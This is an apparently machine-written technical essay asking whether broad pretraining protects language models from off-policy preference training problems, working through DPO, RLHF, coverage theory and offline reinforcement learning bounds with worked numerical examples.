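# Does broad pretraining make language models immune to off-policy training problems?

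## Off-policy preference training and the case for pretraining as protection

Preference training is a late stage of language model training. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one labeled as better, and trains the model to produce responses more like the better one. Very often, people or other models wrote the responses. Such data are called off-policy because they don't come from the model being trained.

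Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, found well before today's language models that off-policy data can wreck training. Yet developers of language models routinely train on such data and mostly get good models. One possible explanation, here called the immunity claim, is that pretraining on a vast corpus makes the mismatch between the data and the model being trained harmless. Few people have written this claim down, so it needs a precise statement before anyone can test it.

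### From next-token prediction to preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

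Pretraining raises the probability of each token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as minimizing the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the corpus and the model. The penalty is severe when the model gives almost no probability to text that does occur, so pretraining pushes a model to cover whatever people write, good or bad. That is the wrong goal for an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds, which a model should know about without asserting it in half of its answers.

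Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first correction: people or models write example responses, and the model trains to predict their tokens. Preference pairs come next, because judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one. To turn judgments into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

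$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the chance.

The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this formula to fit a reward model, a network that scores responses. It then samples fresh responses from the language model, scores them, and adjusts the model to solve

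$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model after SFT, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from it. The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the model in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

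### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. With some rearranging, it becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

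$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but nobody can compute it because it sums over every possible response.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives

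$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards on one prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the DPO loss follows, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one:

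$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's implicit reward for a response, which is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, so it can decrease even while the probability of the preferred response falls, which is called likelihood displacement.

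The algebra is the same whoever wrote the pair. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) conclude in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that methods of this family can use any data distribution, because the exact solution holds for all data. This is true of the exact solution, but training enforces the equation only at the responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of all possible responses. The probabilities of the other responses depend on how the network generalizes. Matrenok and colleagues also warn that with limited data, methods that learn from pairs can let probability drift toward responses outside the dataset.

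### Two distinctions that often merge

"Offline" and "off-policy" sound like synonyms, and many discussions of DPO use them that way. The first word is about timing. Online training samples new responses as it goes, while offline training uses a dataset that was complete before training began. The second word is about authorship. On-policy data come from the model in training, in its current or very recent state; off-policy data come from people, from other models or from a much earlier version. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, organize their whole survey by authorship and treat the online-offline contrast as a related but different question. All four combinations occur:

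| | The model in training wrote the responses | Someone else wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Online | RLHF with PPO, on fresh samples at each step | Training that keeps collecting but also reuses a store of much older experience |
| Offline | DPO on pairs sampled once from the reference model | DPO on a public dataset of other models' responses |

DPO began in the lower left cell, the one people forget. In the original recipe, the developer samples both responses from the reference model, collects labels, and then trains. Rafailov and colleagues knew that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, for which the model that wrote the responses might not be available. For that case, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, which partially corrects the distribution shift. So they did not assume that models were immune to this mismatch, even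 in the paper that made offline preference training popular.

As training proceeds, a model moves away from the version that wrote its preference pairs, so a dataset that was on-policy at the start gradually becomes less so. Some methods therefore collect a new batch after each round of updates, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) classes as only partially online. Whether the data is freshly sampled and whether the model wrote it are separate distinctions, and both matter when interpreting experiments. If PPO beats DPO on a public dataset, the advantage may come from fresh sampling, from training on the model's own outputs, or from the separate reward model, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

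### What goes wrong in classical reinforcement learning

One failure concerns actions that the data never tried. Many algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the standard example, trains this estimate toward the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

that is, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of the best next action is itself an estimate, and the practice of training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. The maximum runs over all actions, including those absent from the dataset, where the network is guessing. It tends to pick out whichever guess is too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the error then travels backward, as each inflated value enters the targets for the states before it.

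Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how bad this gets on a simulated hopping robot. They trained a standard agent on three fixed datasets, which were a large and deliberately varied one, a set of expert demonstrations, and the experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time. In all three settings the agent did much worse than the one that had gathered the data. With expert data its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn at all. The third case is the most instructive because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. Only the agent gathering the data could try an action it had overrated and use the result to correct its estimate.

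The other failure is that mistakes can compound over many steps. A system that imitates an expert sees only the situations the expert encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake the learner may face observations unlike any in its training, where further mistakes become likely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's situations, the best general guarantee on its total mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert can instead label the situations the learner encounters, and the learner errs at rate $\epsilon$ on those, the guarantee grows as $H\epsilon$. For 500 steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, $H^2\epsilon$ is 25 mistakes and $H\epsilon$ is 0.05. A 500-token response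 is 500 steps, and a model trained on other authors' text has practised continuing their sentences, but in use it must continue its own.

### Why text generation may be more forgiving

Unlike a robot, a language model does not have to learn what its actions do, because each new state is the existing text plus one token, as *From r to Q* (2024) sets out. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in finite deterministic settings of this sort, a policy can avoid extrapolation error completely if it keeps to situations and actions that the dataset contains. This condition is hard to meet in language because almost any response of moderate length is absent from every dataset. Knowing what text each token choice produces also doesn't establish whether that text is any good.

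The lack of bootstrapping is a more solid reason. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace extrapolation error to the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping, and a function approximator such as a neural network. DPO uses off-policy data and a neural network, but it doesn't bootstrap. It trains on a judge's verdict on two finished responses, so an overestimate in one situation can't spread through a chain of estimates. Online methods can also do without bootstrapping, since the reward arrives only when the response ends. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the entire response as a single action, and in their tests with PPO on models built from Llama 7B, the reward rose steadily as they relied less on bootstrapped estimates. But a reward model must still extrapolate to score responses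 unlike any it trained on, and Chaudhari and colleagues list incorrect generalization of this kind among the main weaknesses of RLHF.

Errors compounding over steps may also be less of a threat than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, and shows that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the number of steps if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the complexity of the model class stays under control. One reward at the end of a response meets the first condition. Using the same parameters at every position, as a language model does, helps with the second. The paper's small experiments on text generation mostly agreed with the theory, though it describes those results as more nuanced than the ones on control tasks. The theory mainly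 covers cases where the learner could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a large one. It also applies to imitation, where the data show the right behaviour, whereas a preference label on two mediocre responses shows only which is less bad.

Preference training also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. Offline reinforcement learning uses a similar penalty, but normally to keep the learner close to the policy that produced the data, where the data are informative. These are the same policy if the reference model wrote the preference pairs. If another model wrote them, the penalty keeps the model close to behavior for which the dataset may have few labels, so it protects least when a developer would most want protection. DPO also doesn't measure the penalty on fresh samples. It applies the penalty through the probability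 ratios of the responses in the dataset, which gives it little direct control over anything else the model might write.

### Three versions of the immunity claim

These mitigations have little to do with pretraining. Appending a token is deterministic even for an untrained network, and DPO involves no bootstrapping on any model. According to the immunity claim, pretraining on a broad corpus supplies the protection these mitigations don't, which can mean at least three things.

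(a) *The pretrained model gives every response some probability.* The exact solution behind DPO multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on reward, so a response that starts at zero stays there however good it is. Language models avoid this because the function that produces token probabilities never outputs zero. But that is also true of an untrained network, so the literal claim is too weak to be useful. A stronger claim is needed, that good responses get enough probability for training and sampling to find them. Ahmadian and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, as they observe that after pretraining and SFT the probability is concentrated on a few tokens at each step. Zhao and colleagues refine the question by asking whether the model reaches the useful partial texts and whether it then gives the useful next token a real chance.

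(b) *Because of shared features, training on seen responses also changes how the model handles unseen ones.* Chaudhari and colleagues write that pretraining on large amounts of text is necessary for a good initial representation of the space of possible texts. If a model represents another model's courteous correction of an error much as it represents its own, then training on the other model's correction should also change its own. This version directly addresses the problem of untried actions, and it is the one that could justify ignoring who wrote the responses. However, shared features can spread errors from training just as easily as improvements. Evidence against this version would be a model that learns to rank other models' responses correctly while its own output stays the same or gets worse.

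(c) *The model starts so close to good behaviour that it needs little change.* Small changes leave little room for errors to build up and keep the model near the reference model, where the original data stay relevant. If so, off-policy data should work well for refining what the model already does and badly for teaching behaviour it rarely or never shows.

The closest thing to a named source is Ahmadian and colleagues, for version (c). They argue that the instability PPO guards against is not a practical concern in RLHF, because a pretrained model is an extremely strong starting point. In their runs, PPO's limit on update size applied less than 5% of the time on average. But they studied noisy gradients in online training, where the model writes its own responses. They did not argue that responses from other sources would work equally well, and their preferred online method outperformed DPO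 in their comparisons.

### An assumption visible mainly in datasets

The preference data that developers collect reflects the immunity claim. UltraFeedback pools responses from many models and uses GPT-4 to judge them. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, calls it the first prominent open dataset of synthetic preferences. Developers then use the data to train models that contributed nothing to it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws on 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and gives no special role to the model being trained. It cites the variety and quality of the content as its reason for using this range of models.

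Other recipes take all their responses from two fixed models, neither of which is the model being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) built 264,806 pairs, taking every preferred response from one small Qwen model and every dispreferred response from a smaller one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, adopted this approach. The developers first tried to improve the data by using stronger generators, but this brought no gains, probably because both responses in each pair were now too good to differ meaningfully. They then widened the contrast within pairs. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a preference mixture designed for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model raised the average score of a different model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, by 3.18 points over seven benchmarks.

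The reasons these developers give are about data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares UltraFeedback subsets from strong, middling and weak models, and concludes that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. *UltraFeedback* (2023) credits the quality and diversity of its data for its reward model's success on unfamiliar comparisons. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) comes closest to dismissing the mismatch. It finds that distribution shift is not the only factor in preference training, and perhaps not the main one, but it too points to diversity and quality. None of these explanations involves pretraining. All the models are pretrained, so a comparison among datasets cannot show how much pretraining contributes.

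Reusing public preference pairs also doesn't prove that a developer believes pretraining gives immunity. The pairs cost little, and the developer may simply have found that they raise scores. Some developers hedge by adding responses from the model being trained. Lambert's lecture recommends this, based on experiments for the Tülu 3 recipe, because these responses help the loss act on the tokens that the model actually produces. If pretraining gave full immunity, adding them would not help.

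## How much of the space of good responses pretraining covers

Version (a) of the immunity claim holds only if a pretrained model gives good responses enough probability for training and sampling to find them. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) expressed this idea as a quantity that looks measurable and proved that next-token prediction improves it. Their result is the strongest theoretical support for the immunity claim, but it applies to drawing many responses from a model and keeping the best one, which differs from training on a fixed set of pairs.

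### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

Let $\pi$ be a distribution over responses worth having, for example the one that produced the training text, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained model. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that a response drawn from $\pi$ for a random prompt is at least $N$ times as likely under $\pi$ as under the model, so lower is better. For example, if $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}=0.02$, then 2% of responses drawn from $\pi$ are at least 100 times as likely under $\pi$ as under the model.

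The same $N$ can be used as a number of samples. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from a model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose $\pi$ produces a particular good response 30% of the time. If the model is a tenth as likely to produce it, each draw has a 3% chance, and a hundred draws will include it about 95% of the time. If the model is 10,000 times less likely to produce it than $\pi$, a hundred draws will include it about 0.3% of the time.

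For rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on how far the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of the reward of $\pi$. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and $N\ge 2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the shortfall is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. With $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 920 draws keep the shortfall to at most 0.03. For any model and any $\pi$, there is also some reward for which the shortfall is at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. This lower bound describes a worst case, where the reward favors exactly the responses that are much less likely under the model than under $\pi$. With a less adversarial reward, best-of-N can do well despite poor coverage.

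Nobody can compute $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ for a real corpus, because that requires knowing how probable each text was before someone wrote it. *TailSFT* (2026) therefore substitutes pass@K, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $K$ attempts.

### Why next-token prediction improves coverage quickly

Developers usually track pretraining by its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log\hat\pi$ on real text. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence between the corpus and the model. KL divergence is the mean of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$, whereas $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of cases in which that logarithm is at least $\log N$. A few cases with very large values can therefore raise the KL divergence substantially while hardly changing $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

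A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le \mathrm{KL}/(\log N-1)$ for $N$ above $e$. But the KL divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length, so the guarantee becomes very weak for long responses. If the KL divergence is 5, guaranteeing $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le 0.1$ requires an $N$ of about $e^{51}$.

Chen and colleagues use a one-parameter model to show why coverage can be much better than the KL divergence would imply. Suppose the data are zeros and ones, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a one. The model's only parameter is the probability of a one, which maximum likelihood sets to the frequency in the sample. With 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no ones. The fitted model then gives a one zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Yet $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 0.001 for every $N$, because only one draw in a thousand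 from the true distribution is a one. With a much larger sample, the estimated frequency is very likely to be at least half the true frequency, and then the model doesn't underestimate the probability of either outcome by more than a factor of two. In both cases the coverage failure shrinks roughly as one over the number of examples.

The example also shows that a model can get a nearly perfect coverage profile even if it can never output a one. A good profile therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can produce a rare response, which may be the one a developer cares about.

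The paper's main theorem extends the result from this toy example to general classes of models. Its bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ has two parts. The first is the usual statistical error divided by $\log N$, so it shrinks as more draws are allowed. That error depends on how rich the class of models is relative to the number of examples. The second part accounts for responses too rare to show up in the data, like the ones in the example. Neither part depends explicitly on response length.

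The proof relies on the logarithm in the training loss. If a model gives a training example $1/N$ of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that example is $\log N$ lower than the true distribution's. A model that did this on many examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so it could not be the maximum-likelihood choice. In one experiment, small transformers learned to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the path length, but coverage did not change with path length.

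The theorem describes the model that fits the data best, which real pretraining only approximates, usually in about one pass over the corpus. For a simplified linear language model, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can give coverage that worsens as responses get longer. Normalizing the gradients removes this dependence on length. They suspect but have not proved that Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, has a similar benefit.

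### What the corpus has to contain

Coverage of the corpus is only useful if the corpus contains good responses, and much of any corpus is bad. Write $\pi_D$ for the corpus distribution and $\pi_T$ for a policy that always succeeds at some task. The two kinds of failure combine as follows:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{N}(\pi_T\|\hat\pi)\;\le\; K\cdot\mathrm{Cov}_{N/K}(\pi_D\|\hat\pi)+\mathrm{Cov}_{K}(\pi_T\|\pi_D)$$

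The paper's example is a corpus with a 10% chance of a correct response. Let $\pi_T$ be the corpus restricted to its correct responses, so it gives each one ten times its probability in the corpus. With $K=10$ the last term disappears. If the model underrates 0.5% of corpus responses by a factor of 100 or more, it underrates at most 5% of correct responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. A model trained on text that is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore still produce correct answers when sampled, but it needs ten times as many draws and can fail up to ten times as often.

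The upper limit weakens quickly for rarer behavior. If a correct response has a 1 in 100,000 chance in the corpus, the same 0.5% becomes an upper limit of 500 on a probability, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues assume that the corpus covers the task, and they acknowledge that next-token prediction is unlikely to produce coverage otherwise. They also assume that prompts in pretraining and post-training come from the same distribution. Because the probabilities are conditional on the prompt, the corpus needs good text that follows prompts like the ones the finished model will receive.

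Experiments on reinforcement learning are consistent with this dependence on the corpus. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews work in which changing the pretraining mixture changed which behaviors later training amplified, even when the training objective stayed the same.

### When prediction improves and coverage worsens

Another of the graph experiments shows that better prediction does not always mean better coverage. Each graph had four valid paths from start to finish, and the training data always used one particular path. In 90% of the graphs, that path took the odd-numbered node at forks in odd layers and the even-numbered node at forks in even layers. In the other 10%, it did the reverse. A feature of the prompt indicated which rule applied, but the feature was too complex for the model to learn. The model had already trained on an equal mix of these two classes of graph and a third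 class in which the path was random.

KL divergence kept improving during 50,000 steps of fine-tuning on the 90/10 mix, but coverage improved at first and then got worse. When $N$ was large, coverage predicted success within $N$ draws better than KL divergence did.

Simple arithmetic helps explain this. A model that cannot tell the two classes apart might follow each rule half the time. Its KL divergence is 0.69, and it assigns every correct path half its true probability. A model that follows the majority rule 90% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.33, but in the minority class it assigns the correct path a tenth of its true probability. Its $\mathrm{Cov}_5$ is therefore 10%, compared with zero for the first model. With five draws per graph, the first model finds the correct path 97% of the time and the second 94%.

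The skewed data in this experiment came from supervised fine-tuning, which developers usually do between pretraining and preference training. A model can therefore lose some of the coverage it got from pretraining before preference training begins.

### What coverage buys in exploration

Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model, which must come across good responses before it can learn from them. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of responses that a judge must score during this search from the number that the model must generate. They measure coverage by a coefficient $C$, the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any response relative to the reference model. Roughly, $C$ is the number of draws it takes to come across a high-reward response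 by luck.

An algorithm that deliberately seeks informative responses can keep the number of scores it needs low even when coverage is poor, because that number does not depend on $C$. However, any algorithm that accesses the model by sampling must generate on the order of $C$ responses, up to a limit that depends on the KL penalty and the number of features, unless it has scores for a sizeable share of all possible responses.

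The proof uses a problem in which one excellent response is hidden among many useless ones. An algorithm can keep drawing from the reference model until the response turns up, which takes about $C$ draws, or it can search for parameter settings that make the response likely. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Sampling takes few draws when the reference model has good coverage, but otherwise neither method is feasible.

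Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this limit up to polynomial factors. It draws many pairs from the reference model and collects scores only when a pair's features differ enough from those already seen. Online DPO, which samples from the current model, has no such filter, and in the worst case it needs about $C$ scores as well. So for ordinary methods, poor coverage increases the amount of both computation and feedback needed.

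Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of coverage directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation and measured how often each model produced it before and after training:

| Unmodified model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
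| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning on the quotation first raised Qwen3-8B to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. Fine-tuning against the quotation lowered all four models to zero, and none recovered.

A more informative reward could partly make up for poor coverage. When Clay and colleagues gave credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On one competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% with a right-or-wrong reward and to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. These results show that the starting probability matters, because the researchers set it themselves, but one quotation and one problem are too few to establish a general threshold. The results also suggest an advantage of off-policy data, which can show a model good responses it would almost never write.

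Good coverage at the start of training may not last. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct an example using REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO descends. The base model gives the best response at least a one in six chance, so a handful of draws would find it. But REINFORCE drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This can happen when a common, fairly good response gains probability faster than the best one. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much.

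This is a worst-case construction, and Huang and colleagues propose a remedy: repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version of the model in training. If each round of training is accurate enough, then on most prompts the model's chance of giving a best response never falls below half its original value.

Measurements on real models are mixed. According to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), the largest base models often solved more tasks than their post-trained versions when both could make many attempts. In models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, post-training mostly widened coverage because it taught basic skills the base models lacked, such as writing well-formed tool calls.

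### Coverage by the model and coverage by the data

All of these results concern the probability that a model gives to good responses. Training on fixed pairs also depends on whether the pairs cover what the trained model will write. Let $\pi_{\text{good}}$ be a distribution of good responses and $\mu$ the distribution of whoever wrote the pairs. The two quantities are then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{good}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu)$$

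Pretraining improves the left-hand quantity, which describes how well the pretrained model covers the good responses. The right-hand quantity describes how well the data cover the trained model's responses, and it depends on where the pairs came from and how far training moves the model. The two are easy to confuse because the reference model generated the pairs in the original DPO recipe, so $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ were the same.

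Best-of-N sampling needs only a model with good coverage, because a judge scores the responses the model has just written and rejects the bad ones, even if most of them are bad. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't include this check on the model's own new responses.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question: a correct answer with reasons (A), a correct answer without reasons (B) and a confident wrong answer (C). It gives them 30%, 30% and 40% of the probability. Its coverage of good responses is excellent, and best-of-8 with a reliable judge fails less than 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the preference pairs come from a stronger model that never makes this mistake, so every pair prefers A to B and none contains C. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B changes, so these two outcomes have exactly the same loss:

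| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| One outcome | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| Another outcome | 38% | 2% | 60% |

In both outcomes A is 19 times as likely as B, but in the second the model gives the wrong answer, C, more often than before. No pair in the data discourages this. If the model had written its own pairs, 48% of them would have compared C with one of the correct answers.

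The outcome depends on whether the lesson about B carries over to C, as it would under version (b) of the immunity claim. The coverage principle doesn't help answer this, because a model affects the coverage profile only through its probabilities. Chen and colleagues leave measures that account for a model's representations to future work.

In theory, shared features can help somewhat. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* defines coverage through features, so preference pairs can cover a response they do not contain. But its lower bound on the error of learning from fixed pairs depends on the coverage of the model that wrote them. If that was another model, the base model's own coverage does not affect the bound. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes a result that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, whereas online reinforcement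 learning needs only partial coverage.

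## What fixed preference data can guarantee in theory

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, while online reinforcement learning can work with less. It analyzes the original DPO recipe, in which the reference model generates the preference pairs, so the data are on-policy when training starts. The failures it finds therefore come from the data being fixed, not from another model having generated them. If another model did generate the pairs, its distribution would replace the reference model's in the coverage conditions.

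### Global and local coverage

Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

Local coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is within some limit. Since this is a smaller set of policies, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Both constants depend on the worst-covered response, unlike $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, which allows a small share of badly covered ones.

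Song and colleagues grant both methods the same accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses that the reference model writes. For RLHF this is the reward model's error, and for DPO it is the error of the implicit reward. With $J$ for the KL-penalized reward that both methods try to maximize, and $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximizes it, the bounds are, up to constant factors,

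$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Both proofs bound the shortfall by the learned reward's error in comparing a response from the ideal policy with one from the trained policy. The data limit this error only on responses from the reference model. If neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does, the mean squared error on these comparisons is at most $C^2$ times the mean squared error on pairs of responses from the reference model. The root mean squared error is therefore at most $C$ times as large.

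RLHF and DPO differ in how far the trained policy can move from the reference model. RLHF returns the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. If scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed $2R/\beta$ (20 when $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$), so the data needs to cover only policies within that limit. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities and has no such limit. Its trained policy could in principle be anywhere, so its guarantee has to account for every policy.

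RLHF loses this advantage if the reward model can output arbitrarily large scores. Song and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because implementations usually clip or normalize the scores.

### A response the data never showed

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The first two have a true reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.05 on each of them, a mean squared error of only 0.0025. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the change in probability, so

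$$\pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=0.5\,e^{-0.05/0.1}\approx 0.30$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 0.39 goes to the third response. That response is now the model's most frequent answer to this prompt, although nobody judged it.

This error doesn't increase the DPO loss. Both implicit rewards are wrong by the same amount, so their difference is still zero and the model still correctly predicts a 50% preference. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same reward error more harmful. At $\beta=0.05$ the third response gets 63%, and at $\beta=0.01$ it gets over 99%.

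The KL penalty in $J$ is infinite here because the trained model writes something the reference model never writes. DPO is derived from this objective, yet it can return a policy whose value is minus infinity. RLHF with bounded scores cannot do this, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by finite factors, which leaves a probability of zero at zero. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss.

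The example shows that at least one policy fits the data well and behaves badly, but not that gradient descent from a pretrained model would find it. Song and colleagues analyze what the data can determine and don't study how training reaches a policy. One could therefore still defend the immunity claim by arguing that pretrained models tend to end up at the harmless policies.

### Why some probability everywhere is not enough

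A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so version (a) of the immunity claim, read literally, rules out an infinite penalty. The amount of protection this gives depends on how small the probabilities are.

An ordinary 200-token response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.5 under the reference model has a probability of $2^{-200}$, or about $6\times10^{-61}$. A policy that always wrote this response would make it $2^{200}$ times as likely as the reference model does, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $2^{200}$. The squared reward error is typically inversely proportional to the number of preference pairs. Bringing DPO's bound down to 0.1 would then take something like $10^{122}$ pairs, so the bound guarantees nothing in practice.

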